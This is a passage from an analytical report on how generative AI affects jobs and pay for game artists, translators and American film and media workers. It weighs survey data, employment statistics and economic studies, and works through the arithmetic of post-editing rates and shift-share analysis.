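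Individual workers are sometimes more definite that AI has taken jobs. A business director in Washington State told GDC that they had lost a job to AI and knew countless others who had. Nobody has checked this account against what the company did with the work.

AI can also make job losses permanent when it didn't cause the original layoffs. Suppose a studio dismisses ten artists because a publisher has withdrawn its funding. Two years later the funding returns, but the studio hires back only six because its remaining artists now use generators. AI has then eliminated four jobs, although nobody cited it when the artists were laid off. Some workers may already be in this position. Among respondents who had lost jobs one to two years before the January survey, 36 per cent still hadn't found another, although a shortage of investment could also explain this.

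Investors' enthusiasm for AI may also lead to job losses. The programmer in India also told GDC that investors wanted quick returns from games so that they could put the money into generative AI. Artists who lose jobs this way lose them because of AI, but this isn't displacement, because no AI tool has done their work.

The survey includes few of the workers who may lose the most work to generative AI. Large studios buy many of their simpler assets from outsourcing companies, often in Asia and eastern Europe. If a studio in California generates props such as barrels instead of ordering them, any job losses happen at the supplier. More than half the respondents lived in the United States, 2 per cent in India and 1 per cent in China. Companies that make parts of other studios' games employed about 4 per cent of respondents, or fewer than 90 people.

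Freelance postings are a partial substitute, and 3D modelling kept roughly the same share of Upwork's between early 2025 and early 2026.

### Studios that refuse

About 16 per cent of the January respondents worked for companies that ban generative AI altogether, and 6 per cent for companies that require it. Most of the others could choose whether to use it or had a list of approved tools.

More than 1,600 people told GDC what guides their decisions on AI, and about 30 per cent of the answers opposed using it for any purpose. The main objections were that companies had trained the tools on other people's work, and that the tools consume a lot of energy and might replace jobs. The owner of an independent studio in Norway said the studio has no use for tools that make assets because making the game "is what gives us joy".

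Studios also have commercial reasons to be cautious about generated art. Players often react angrily to it, and one designer in California keeps quiet about using AI for fear of a backlash. CVL Economics noted that generated content can't be copyrighted, a serious drawback for a studio that hopes to sell toys of its characters. In its survey, 84 per cent of managers thought it important to promote the human-made side of their products.

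Many refusals to use AI cover only the finished game. An audio director in New York said that nothing the studio generates with AI reaches players. A solo developer in Washington State can't compete without some AI but won't put its output in a game. Such rules protect modellers and texture artists better than concept artists, because players never see concept drawings and a studio could generate every early sketch and still truthfully advertise its game as made by hand.

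Refusing is easiest for people who own the studio. One artist in Ukraine called AI theft but uses it, "otherwise I'm gonna get fired".

### The way in for beginners

Beginners in game art often start with props and other simple objects, which are also the easiest assets to generate with AI. CVL Economics expected job losses to be mostly at entry level and warned that studios would lack experienced people 10 to 20 years later.

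Students and teachers report a bad market. Of about 50 students in the January survey, 74 per cent worried about their prospects in games, and one had been applying for internships for three years without success. Of 105 educators, 87 per cent expected the industry's situation to make it harder for graduates to find work or had already seen this happen.

But the educators' question was about the economy and the industry in general. Students who explained their worries mentioned AI alongside a shortage of junior posts and competition from experienced people who had lost their jobs. That competition alone could shut beginners out. Of those who had lost a job in the past two years, 48 per cent were still looking for one. A studio that can hire a modeller with eight years' experience for a junior post has little reason to train a graduate.

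To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know whether studios have cut junior posts more in prop modelling, where generators are good, than in rigging, where they are weaker. The GDC surveys don't break down hiring that finely. If investment recovers and hiring resumes, the number of junior prop artists studios take on will be a much better test than the existing evidence.

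## Translators

Translators have competed with machines for much longer than 3D artists, who have had usable generators for only a few years. Translation therefore shows how such competition develops over a decade or more.

The first serious attempt at machine translation ran on an IBM 701 computer in 1954, and Cold War governments hoped to use the technology to read Russian science. Research funding dried up after an influential 1966 report cast doubt on its feasibility, as the economist Frey recounts in an essay for the German foundation Convoco. Babel Fish brought free translation to the web in 1997, followed by Google Translate in 2006 and its phone app in 2010. Google then switched to neural networks, which made translations much more fluent. The transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, was a machine translation tool at Google in 2017, five years before ChatGPT existed, according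 to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*.

Freelance translators lost work soon after Google Translate switched to neural machine translation in 2016 and 2017. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* treats the switch as a natural experiment and finds that translation jobs on a large freelance site fell, both in total and for individual translators. Jobs fell more for analytical texts than for cultural or emotional ones.

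Translation as a whole still looked healthy in 2023 and 2024. In *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), the labour-data company Lightcast reported that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals. Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs for translators?* (2024) made a similar point, although the language app Duolingo had just cut translators. But counts of jobs and postings did not measure a change in what agencies were asking translators to do.

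### How post-editing changes pay

Many translators get their work from agencies, which find the clients and set the rates. In post-editing, the agency translates the text by machine, then sends the original and the machine's version to a translator, who compares them sentence by sentence, corrects mistakes and improves the style. The agency pays less per word for this work because it expects it to go faster than translating from scratch.

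In *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times newsletter, a Czech translator said that one big subtitling agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and now offers $1.50 for post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said that agencies in that field had cut their rates per word by about half.

*Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) provides more systematic figures from a survey of 176 freelancers in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing. At these rates, post-editing pays more per hour only if it is more than about 1.67 times as fast as translation (0.10 / 0.06). The table applies these rates to invented speeds.

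| Work | Rate per word | Words per hour | Income per hour | Income from 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from scratch | €0.10 | 300 | €30 | €1,000 |
| Post-editing a poor machine version | €0.06 | 400 | €24 | €600 |
| Post-editing at the break-even speed | €0.06 | 500 | €30 | €600 |
| Post-editing a good machine version | €0.06 | 700 | €42 | €600 |

When the machine version is good, the translator earns 40 per cent more per hour but 40 per cent less from the same text. To get back to €1,000, they have to find another 6,700 words to edit. The Czech subtitler would have to work 3.3 times as fast to keep the same hourly income.

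Translators dispute that post-editing is much faster than translating from scratch. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that thoroughly checking a machine translation is two or three times harder than translating. A translator can speed up by checking less, and a client who can't read both languages may not notice.

A rate per word also leaves the translator with the risk that the machine's version is bad. An hourly rate shifts that risk to the client, and most freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland preferred one for post-editing. Belgian agencies mostly paid by the word, and in 81 per cent of cases they paid less for sentences that matched earlier translations. Swiss freelancers with direct clients mostly charged by the hour for post-editing, at about 90 francs, which was close to their rate for revising a human translation.

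Belgian agencies' average rate for translation from scratch, not adjusted for inflation, has barely changed since 2018. Translators can still earn less per word because agencies now offer some of that work as lower-paid post-editing. If half of a translator's words move from translation at €0.10 to post-editing at €0.06, the average falls to €0.08, although neither rate has changed. Surveys that cover only translation rates will not show this skill devaluation.

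### Slower growth, then fewer jobs

Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010 to see whether machine translation affected jobs. They measured local interest in the tool and tested whether translator employment did worse where people used it more.

Such a comparison could be misleading. A city with many recent immigrants, for example, might use Google Translate heavily and also need more interpreters. The two economists therefore used an instrumental variable to isolate differences in use caused by an outside factor unlikely to affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none. The negative relationship remained after these checks.

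A 1 per cent rise in the use of AI translation reduced growth in translator jobs by about 0.7 percentage points, according to summaries by Coconote and Mindplex in *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025). Frey estimates that about 28,000 more jobs for translators and interpreters would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without the technology. Job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese also became scarcer where people used it more.

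Bureau Works, a translation-software vendor, objects that searches for Google Translate reflect what ordinary people do, while most translation work comes from companies with long-term contracts. This is a fair criticism. Translators can also work for clients anywhere in the country, so comparing local areas may miss much of the effect.

The 28,000 jobs are the difference between actual employment and an estimate of what it would have been without machine translation. The number of American interpreters and translators rose from 68,200 in 2016, according to official figures that the trade news site Slator reported in 2018, to about 78,300 in 2023. The summary of VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), a column on the same study, refers to a "decline in translator employment", but this means a shortfall against the estimate, not a fall in numbers. If the study counts jobs in the same way as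 the official figures, there would have been about 106,000 in 2023 without machine translation, so the occupation was roughly a quarter smaller than it might have been. This could have happened without any translator losing a job, though some people who would have become translators did something else.

The total number of jobs fell later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 jobs for 2025, about 6 per cent fewer than in 2023. Self-employed people held 32 per cent of the jobs in 2023, according to Slator, and 28 per cent in 2025. Almost all the loss was therefore among the self-employed, whose number fell from about 25,100 to about 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200.

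The Financial Times, using data on employees only, found that translators' share of American employment was almost 20 per cent below its peak and that their numbers had fallen markedly over the past five years. If both sets of figures are right, most of the job losses among employees came before 2023. All these counts combine translators with interpreters, so the decline among translators alone may be steeper.

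The sources also seem to disagree about pay. The Financial Times puts translators' typical wages below the whole-economy average, but the Bureau's median for employed interpreters and translators in 2025 was $60,170, against $50,980 for all occupations. The newspaper may have compared them with a mean, which a few very high salaries pull up. Translators' median pay fell from 25 per cent above the general median in 2016 to 18 per cent above it in 2025. It rose by only 0.4 per cent in 2025, which is a cut after inflation.

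Girletti and Lefer summarise the results of the European Language Industry Survey, the best regular source for Europe. In 2024, for the first time, freelancers reported an overall fall in both work and prices. In 2025, fewer than half thought translation was a viable long-term career, and 23 per cent were considering leaving it. Among those with under two years' experience, the share who thought the career viable fell from 69 to 41 per cent in a year.

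Still, 57 per cent of the freelancers in 2025 said they earned enough from their work. Some of the least satisfied may already have left, since the number who replied fell from 919 to 654. Results were more positive in a different European survey of about 600 people in 2024, where about 70 per cent said their rates had risen or stayed the same and only 35.5 per cent had less work. Among Girletti and Lefer's own respondents, 60 per cent of the Swiss were satisfied with their income, compared with 38 per cent of the Belgians, who were younger on average and depended more on agencies.

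### The inflection point

Machine translation may have helped some translators before it began to hurt them. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) propose in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* that AI normally helps the workers in an occupation at first and then, past a certain point, replaces them.

A difference-in-differences study of a large freelance platform compared translators and web developers with similar freelancers in construction design, from May to October 2022 and from January to October 2023. Relative to the construction designers, translators took on 9.0 per cent fewer jobs and earned 29.7 per cent less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers took on 6.4 per cent more jobs and earned 66.5 per cent more.

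The earnings figures are less precise than they look. Like Hui and colleagues' results, they depend on how the researchers handled months without any work. If the researchers added one dollar to each month's earnings before taking logarithms, as is common, a drop from $300 to nothing counts as a fall of 5.7 on the log scale. The published average fall of 0.353, or about 30 per cent, could then mean that about 6 months in every 100 went from paid to unpaid. Counted in cents, the same losses would have come out as a 47 per cent fall. The researchers also tried weighting the comparison freelancers differently, which gives a fall of about 15 per cent for translators and a rise of 23 per cent for web developers.

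To explain the contrast, Qiao and colleagues use a model in which n identical workers compete. AI can do a share a of the tasks in each job. This cuts a worker's cost per job from c to (1 − a)c, but it also shrinks the market, because some clients now use AI instead of hiring anyone. S(a) is the most that any client would pay a worker for a job, and it falls as a rises. The price falls by b for every extra job that workers supply. Each worker then does this many jobs:

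jobs per worker = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] / [b(n + 1)]

As AI improves, the number of jobs rises as long as workers' costs fall faster than S(a). The inflection point is where the two fall at the same rate. After that, each improvement in AI leaves workers with fewer jobs and less profit.

Suppose c is €60 and S(a) is 100 − 80a². The top of the formula is 40 when AI can do none of the tasks. It rises to a peak of 51 when AI can do 37.5 per cent of them, falls back to 40 at 75 per cent, and drops to 20 when AI can do them all. Workers in this example would have good reason to welcome early versions of the tool.

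Qiao and colleagues assume that AI takes clients slowly at first and then faster and faster. The inflection point follows from that assumption, so the model doesn't prove that every occupation has one. The researchers also keep the number of workers fixed, although newcomers could enter during the good years and compete away the gains.

They tested the idea on 13 markets by separately estimating the effects of ChatGPT's release and its upgrade to GPT-4 in March 2023. As the model predicts, no market went from loss to gain. But only three started with a loss (translation, writing, and language tutoring with interpreting), so there was little chance to see a reversal. For web developers, GPT-4 added almost nothing, although any improvement should have helped them if they were still well short of the point.

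The results for other markets cast doubt on the comparison with construction designers. Photographers gained about 24 per cent more jobs relative to construction designers, and chatbots probably did not cause that. Interest rates rose sharply in those years, so construction designers may simply have had fewer buildings to design. In that case, the comparison overstates the web developers' gain and understates the translators' loss. Demirci and colleagues, who used other comparison groups, found that software and web postings fell over almost the same months.

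Later evidence supports placing web developers before the inflection point, but only experienced ones. The Financial Times reported that by 2026 experienced software developers wrote little or no code by hand and spent more time on coordination and judgement. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found falling employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 in American payroll records up to September 2025. Beginners seem to have passed the inflection point while experienced developers have not, which can't happen in a model where all workers are identical.

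In translation, experience seems to have the opposite effect. Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators were more likely than others to leave the platform after ChatGPT. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse to post-edit machine translations, and that less skilled people take the work instead. This fits Autor and Thompson's theory about tools that take over the expert part of a job. If Rawson is right, though, correcting a translation properly takes as much skill as writing one, and agencies are paying for it as if it took less.

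### Legal, spoken and literary work

Companies have been quickest to automate the translation of news summaries, customer-service replies and internal messages, according to a summary by Taiwan's National Immigration Agency of a January 2026 CNN report. Few readers of such texts care about style, and mistakes seldom do much harm.

Legal translation is more protected from automation because mistakes can be expensive and some courts and government agencies require an expert human translator to sign off on the translation. The translator also has to understand both legal systems, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee explained in an article that the blog Chemjobber (2023) quotes. The blogger once used Google to translate a Chinese patent and got most of what was needed, but found the key detail only by searching character by character.

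When a translation requires an expert's signature, clients still need a translator but may pay less, because they can ask the translator to check and sign a machine's version. A translator of legal texts told the Financial Times that rates had fallen by half.

Interpreters translate speech, often in courtrooms or hospitals, where a misunderstanding can do immediate harm and there is no time to revise. Most American states require court interpreters to be certified. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for sign-language interpreters to grow as video relay services, which let deaf people make calls through an interpreter, become more common. Online interpreting work may be less secure. Qiao and colleagues, who group interpreting with language tutoring, found that completed jobs in that category fell by about 18 per cent relative to construction design, though tutoring may account for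 much of the decline.

Clients hire literary translators for style as well as meaning, and the smaller effect of Google's neural system on cultural and emotional texts suggests that they valued this. Translators of genre novels are less protected. Kronenberg (2025), in *Are Translators Necessary?*, argues against AI in literary translation and discusses a Dutch publisher's plan to use it for commercial fiction. Literary work was also not a well-paid alternative to other translation. In a 2018 Finnish study that Girletti and Lefer cite, literary translators earned less than those who worked for businesses or on film and television.

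### Whether cheaper translation creates more work

Cheap translation benefits people outside the profession. Frey argues that language barriers can hold back trade as much as tariffs do, and that machine translation could let a small firm in Nairobi or Dhaka bid for projects abroad. Some of those firms would never have paid a translator, so their use of machine translation displaces nobody. If they grow, they may need a person to translate contracts and interpret in negotiations.

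Translators gain from the extra demand only if it reaches them. At Belgian agency rates, they would need to post-edit 1.67 times as many words of machine output as they used to translate to earn the same total income. If clients publish half of the machine output without paying anyone to check it, the total number of words translated has to grow to 3.3 times its former level. The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping post-editing because they are satisfied with the raw output.

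Revenue in the American industry had no such boom. Frey cites growth from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, or about 10 per cent. Consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent over the same years, so unless the revenue figures are already adjusted for inflation, the industry shrank in real terms before ChatGPT was released.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 2 per cent more jobs for interpreters and translators by 2035 because, it says, computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. Its earlier forecast of 18 per cent growth between 2016 and 2026 was too optimistic. By 2025 the occupation was only 8 per cent larger than in 2016, and it was shrinking.

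## Film, media and arts jobs in American employment statistics

American film studios, broadcasters and publishers have lost many more jobs since 2022 than the translation profession has. Official statistics record these losses month by month, so few people dispute their size, but economists disagree about how much generative AI contributed to them.

### Which industries shrank and which grew

American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, roughly 50,000 of them in the last year, according to Politano's *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Apricitas Economics. Media employment had previously fallen this badly only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but this time there was no general recession.

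The film and television industry lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of its total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Newspapers and magazines had already been cutting jobs for decades. Broadcasting, streaming and graphic design, which had been fairly stable, also shrank.

Richard Florida, the urbanist who coined the term "creative class", told Fortune that he wasn't sure Politano's numbers were right. But Gioino (2026) made a separate count for the magazine in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout* and reached a similar total. Gioino counted 120,000 jobs lost in film and sound recording between August 2022 and August 2026, 29,000 in broadcasting and streaming, and 40,000 in publishing. The publishing figures stop in 2025, which may explain part of the gap with Politano's.

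Performing arts and spectator sports gained about 67,000 jobs over the same four years, while every branch of digital media lost jobs. Politano considers this contrast between in-person entertainment and digital media perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence.

This is an informal difference-in-differences with live entertainment as the comparison group, which is a poor choice because theatres and stadiums were probably still rehiring after the pandemic in 2022. Cinemas, which also depend on attendance, employed slightly fewer people in February 2026 than in August 2022.

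Politano also names other possible causes, including mergers in Hollywood, production moving abroad and audiences moving to social media. Media firms say little about their use of AI, because it could anger the public and weaken their copyrights, so outsiders can hardly measure its share of the losses. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the same figures, but its title presents AI as the cause, while Politano's title is phrased as a question.

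### Film production month by month

Employment in film and video production fell from 289,100 in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026).

| Period | Jobs at the start | Jobs at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to January 2023 | 289,100 | 233,400 | −55,700 |
| January 2023 to February 2024 | 233,400 | 232,800 | −600 |
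| February 2024 to February 2026 | 232,800 | 185,200 | −47,600 |

More than half of the loss came before the end of January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and no video generator could replace a film crew. The writers' and actors' strikes of that year had not yet begun. Studios were cutting back after the streaming boom, but employment fell by 35,700 in a single month, a drop so abrupt that it may partly be a statistical artifact.

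During the strikes, employment fell as low as 204,100, but by February 2024 it had returned to its February 2023 level. The strikes may still have done lasting damage if studios used the pause to cancel projects.

AI could have had the most effect in the last two years of the table, when the tools were better and more studios had them. Even if it had caused every job loss in those two years, it would account for less than half of the fall in employment since the peak.

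The peak was also unusually high. Film production employed an average of 243,700 people in 2019, so about 45,000 of the 104,000 jobs lost since October 2022 were jobs the industry had added during the boom. The other 58,500 losses left employment well below its pre-pandemic level.

As with the layoffs at game companies, we need to know whether the work continued without these workers to tell whether AI displaced them. Much of it did not continue in Los Angeles, where Gioino reports that shoot days fell 46 per cent, from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025. If studios had simply replaced people with AI, they could have kept filming as much with smaller crews. But some shoots may have moved elsewhere, and AI itself can reduce shoot days, because a studio that generates a crowd scene no longer needs a day to film it.

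The film and sound recording industries continued to lose jobs in 2026, shedding 3,600 in June, when the whole economy added 57,000 (Manfredi, 2026, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*). That left them with fewer jobs than at any time since 1995, apart from the pandemic. CVL Economics forecast that AI would disrupt 118,500 jobs in film, television and broadcasting by 2026. That figure is close to the number actually lost, but the forecast was wrong if something other than AI caused most of the losses.

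### How Otis College divided California's losses

*Creative Disruption* (2026), a report by Patrick Adler and Taner Osman for Otis College, a Los Angeles art school, makes the most detailed case that AI was not responsible for the loss of creative jobs in California. The state's creative economy shrank from 848,000 jobs in late 2022 to about 734,000 in 2025. Employment fell by 29.6 per cent in film, television and sound and by 33.8 per cent in traditional media.

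Part of their argument relies on a shift-share analysis, which divides a change in local employment into three components. The national component is the change that would have occurred if local jobs had grown at the same rate as all American employment. The industry component is the further change that would have occurred if they had grown at the industry's national rate instead. The regional component is the remainder, which reflects how much better or worse the industry did locally than nationally.

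If E is the number of local jobs at the start, g the growth rate of all American employment, i the industry's national growth rate and r its local growth rate, then

change in jobs = E × g + E × (i − g) + E × (r − i)

Suppose a Californian industry starts with 100,000 jobs. American employment as a whole grows by 3 per cent, but this industry shrinks by 20 per cent nationally and by 30 per cent in California. The national component is a gain of 3,000 jobs, the industry component is a loss of 23,000 and the regional component is a loss of 10,000. These add up to the actual loss of 30,000.

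Otis College attributes half of the 114,000 jobs lost across California's creative economy to industry-wide trends and the other half to conditions in the state. California's creative economy had previously added 18,000 jobs in 2017–2019 and 68,000 between 2020 and late 2022. Regional conditions slowed growth only slightly in the second period.

Dividing the losses into industry and regional components can't rule out AI as a cause. In the invented example, if AI had eliminated 15 per cent of the industry's jobs in every state, all 15,000 of the resulting losses in California would count towards the industry component. The regional component would include an effect of AI only if Californian firms had replaced a larger share of their workers than firms elsewhere did.

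The industry component is probably also larger than half of the net loss. American employment grew in those years, so the national component was a gain, and industry losses had to cancel it before any net loss appeared. If American employment grew by 3 per cent, the national component was a gain of about 25,000 jobs and the industry component a loss of about 82,000. Any nationwide effect of AI would be hidden in the industry component.

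The regional half has another problem. Otis College divides the creative economy into nine sectors and gives the largest California-specific losses as 4,500 jobs in creative goods, 4,500 among independent artists and managers, 4,100 in fashion and 4,000 in new media. If none of the other five sectors lost more than 4,000 jobs, the total can't exceed 37,100, well short of 57,000.

The list may omit a sector, or the 57,000 may come from comparing California with the national creative economy as a whole instead of sector by sector. In that case, a nationwide collapse in film jobs would look partly like a Californian problem, because California has an unusually large film industry.

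Film provides 19 per cent of California's creative jobs, or about 139,000. Its employment fell by 29.6 per cent, which implies a loss of about 59,000 jobs, half of all the creative jobs lost in the state. National employment in film and sound recording fell by a similar 27 per cent. The periods differ slightly, and California makes up a large part of the national figure, but most of the decline in film seems to have been industry-wide.

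### The causes other than AI

Otis College blames the job losses in film and television on the end of "Peak TV". Streaming companies competed for subscribers by making huge amounts of new material, but subscriptions didn't cover the cost, so they cut budgets and made far less. California suffered most because it makes so much expensive, studio-produced work. This explanation fits the monthly figures better than one based on AI, because it accounts for both the peak in 2022 and the sharp fall immediately afterwards.

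Production costs also drive work out of the state. Prices in California are about 11 per cent above the national average, and housing costs are more than 50 per cent higher, so employers must pay more for the same worker. Lower-paid jobs are the most likely to move. But California was already expensive during the boom, so high costs alone can't explain why its creative industries started to do so much worse after 2022. Costs may have mattered more once studios had less money to spend.

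Advertisers have moved their spending from television, radio and print to digital and streaming platforms. They buy shorter, cheaper advertisements, which need smaller crews, and the large agencies have merged. Newspapers and broadcasters have lost audiences as people also moved online. Inflation and uncertainty about tariffs have hurt fashion and creative goods.

Otis College doesn't estimate how many jobs each of these causes eliminated. The argument for them depends largely on ruling out AI, and therefore on how reliable the test of AI's effect is.

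AI can also make some of these causes worse. Short online videos already cost advertisers less than television commercials, and AI can lower the cost further for those who switch. Film and television are also losing viewers to amateur online videos, and Politano notes that AI helps make a growing number of these. If viewers watch generated videos instead of a series, a studio may cancel it even if the studio hasn't used AI. The camera operators and carpenters would then lose their jobs along with the writers, even though AI can't do a carpenter's tasks.

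### Did exposed workers do worse?

If AI replaced workers directly, the occupations whose tasks it does best should have lost the most jobs. Otis College tested this with three measures of exposure to AI: Eloundou and colleagues' task ratings, a Pew Research Center measure based on broader work activities, and a measure by Felten and colleagues that compares what AI can do with the abilities a job requires.

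On all three measures, the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI grew faster than the rest of the economy after 2022. Writers, software developers and artists gained jobs, while actors and dancers, who are much less exposed, lost them. This comparison is better evidence than the shift-share analysis because it should show a nationwide effect of AI. The losses among actors and dancers also suggest that something other than AI reduced employment.

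But two of the exposure measures used in the test are poorly suited to this question. Eloundou and colleagues rated what language models can do, which is weak evidence of whether an image generator can replace an illustrator. Felten and colleagues published their index in 2021, before most of the tools in question existed.

Growth in a broad group can also hide losses within it. For example, if the most exposed quarter consisted of 300,000 software developers and 50,000 illustrators, a 10 per cent rise in developers and a 20 per cent fall in illustrators would still leave the group nearly 6 per cent larger. Otis College reports that artists gained jobs too, which partly answers this objection, but "artists" is itself a broad group.

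It is unclear which workers the test covers. The main text describes the exposed group as creative jobs in California, but the methods description refers to national data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey. If the data are national, there could be losses among exposed workers in California despite growth elsewhere.

Otis College also compared sectors and found that California did not lag furthest behind the country in those most exposed to AI. This helps to rule out faster AI adoption by Californian firms trying to save on high wages, but the comparison can't detect an effect that was equally strong across the country. The finding that highly exposed sectors matched or beat the national pace also seems to contradict the researchers' statement elsewhere in the report that every sector in California fell behind.

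Their figures also show, however, that AI use was more common in the industries that lost jobs. In a Census Bureau survey, 46 per cent of publishing firms, 43 per cent of film and sound recording firms and 41 per cent of broadcasters used AI, compared with about a fifth of performing arts and sports firms and of all American firms. This is weak evidence that AI caused the losses, because several production studios told the researchers that they use AI mainly for email, billing and other office work. Struggling firms may also adopt AI to save money.

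The researchers interviewed more than 20 creative professionals, and none said AI had replaced a whole role. The owner of a visual-effects company described a television production where paying 15 artists to correct AI output cancelled the savings. But a video editor said, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore", and had been told about the great tools available instead. That is close to displacement, even though AI does only some of an assistant editor's tasks. People who had already lost their jobs might have described more such cases. Another editor hides their use of AI for fear of seeming expendable, so employers may not know how much work AI does.

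### Artists' earnings and hours

Christos Makridis, an economist at Arizona State University, used American data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to generative AI. In a summary of the study, *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, Makridis (2026) describes it as a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how the two groups changed after modern generative AI was released in late 2022. The data came from employers' reports of jobs and wages and from the American Community Survey, a large household survey that also covers the self-employed.

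In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis gives AI exposure scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special-effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. The scores come from Eloundou and colleagues' measure of language models, so they may be a poor guide to the effect of image and music generators.

Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not clearly fall relative to the others. Most estimates were close to zero, and some were slightly positive. In the household survey, the relative earnings of exposed artists rose modestly in 2023, but some of that gain faded in 2024. The margins of error were large, Makridis told the W. P. Carey School of Business (*Post-ChatGPT*, 2026). The study is therefore evidence against a collapse in artists' pay, but it could easily miss a small fall.

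Employment in some highly exposed occupations grew more slowly than in less exposed ones in 2023, though the difference was modest and did not appear in every version of the analysis. Makridis points out that employers can stop hiring before they change anyone's pay, so an early effect would probably appear in employment first.

Hours changed more clearly than earnings. Exposed artists worked longer hours from 2022 onwards, which Makridis thinks may reflect more drafts, experiments and coordination. If someone's hours rise by 4 per cent and their annual earnings stay the same, their hourly pay falls by almost 4 per cent. Stable earnings can therefore conceal some skill devaluation. However, ChatGPT came out too late in 2022 to have affected much of that year's work, so at least some of the increase in hours probably had another cause.

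The 2023 strikes may also distort the comparison, because they hit actors especially hard and actors are in the less exposed group. If the strikes reduced actors' work and earnings, the more exposed artists would look better by comparison, even if AI had harmed them.

### Industries that depend on copyright

In *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026) of the US Copyright Office compared industries instead of occupations. They found that employment in film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting and content provision fell by 6.0 per cent on average between the last quarters of 2022 and 2024, while employment in all other industries rose by 3.9 per cent. This is a fall of about 9.5 per cent relative to all other industries (0.940 / 1.039 ≈ 0.905).

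Their difference-in-differences estimate is a loss of 1,432 workers for an average copyright-intensive industry in one state. The estimate also counts growth in comparison industries, so the copyright-intensive industry itself need not have lost that many workers. Suppose a copyright-intensive industry with 10,000 workers loses 6 per cent, or 600, while a comparison industry with 20,000 gains 3.9 per cent, or 780. The estimated effect is then a loss of 1,380, more than half of which comes from hiring in the comparison industry.

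The estimate also assumes that these industries would otherwise have grown in parallel with all the others, from hospitals to restaurants. A test of the years before 2023 offers only weak support for this assumption, because its p-value of 0.089 was just above the usual 0.05 threshold for finding that the trends differed. Leaving out New York and California during the strikes made no material difference to the estimate, but that check doesn't account for the streaming bust, which lasted much longer. Palmedo and colleagues warn that the industries may also have been recovering differently from the pandemic, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

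The category is also very broad. It counts software companies as publishers, so job losses among programmers could look like losses in publishing, and a hiring boom at software firms could hide job cuts at newspapers.

The study's main analysis compares employment in these industries with the number of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. After generative AI arrived, each additional advertisement was associated with about 4.6 fewer workers aged 22 to 24 and about 2.5 more aged 25 to 34. Generative AI cannot explain most of the lower employment among the youngest workers, because each additional advertisement was already associated with 3.7 fewer of them before it arrived. One possible explanation is that cities differ in the kinds of companies that hire AI specialists.

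Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose by 8 per cent between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300. The share in which employers asked for AI skills rose from 10 to 15 per cent. Adobe interprets these results as a redistribution of creative work, but it sells Photoshop and generative AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

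The 8 per cent increase in postings is not good evidence either way. Adobe took the first set of postings from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, but changes to Indeed's policy forced it to get the second from Revelio Labs instead. The increase could easily come from this change of source, or from the difference between autumn and spring hiring.

In Adobe's own survey, several respondents said they were making fewer social media posts because clients now generated the posts themselves. Job postings would not show this sign of displacement.

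### Freelancers missing from the payrolls

Most of these job totals come from payroll records, which leave out the self-employed. The "independent artists" category in California's payroll figures covers only people who work for an employer in that sector, and most independent artists don't. The figures that Palmedo and colleagues use are narrower still because they count only people employed throughout a full quarter, so a camera assistant who works on a six-week shoot may never appear in them.

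Payroll figures can overstate losses as well as understate them. Payroll jobs in film production and cinemas together fell by about 21 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly figures. Another official series, FRED's *Employment for Information*, which covers the film and video industries and includes many self-employed people, fell by 16 per cent. The two series don't cover exactly the same businesses, but the gap may also be because some employees became freelancers, or because freelancers kept more of their work than employees did.

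What happens to a single worker can look quite different in each kind of data:

| Event | Payroll count | Household count of occupations | Household survey of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A studio dismisses a designer, who goes freelance and earns less | One job lost | No change | Lower earnings |
| A freelance illustrator loses half of their commissions | No change | No change | Lower earnings |
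| A freelance illustrator gives up and takes a job in a shop | No change | One artist fewer | Illustrator drops out of the average for artists |

Politano's count and the figure of 114,000 jobs lost in California would both include the designer but neither illustrator, because they cover only payroll jobs. Both totals could therefore leave out freelancers who lost work. If some people moved from payroll jobs to freelance work, the totals would also overstate how many left the industry.

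The exposure test can miss lost work because the Current Population Survey counts self-employed people as employed. A dismissed designer who finds a few small commissions still counts as a working designer. The number of artists could rise while many of them had less work and lower pay. Otis College's finding that exposed occupations grew is compatible with the kind of losses that British illustrators described in surveys.

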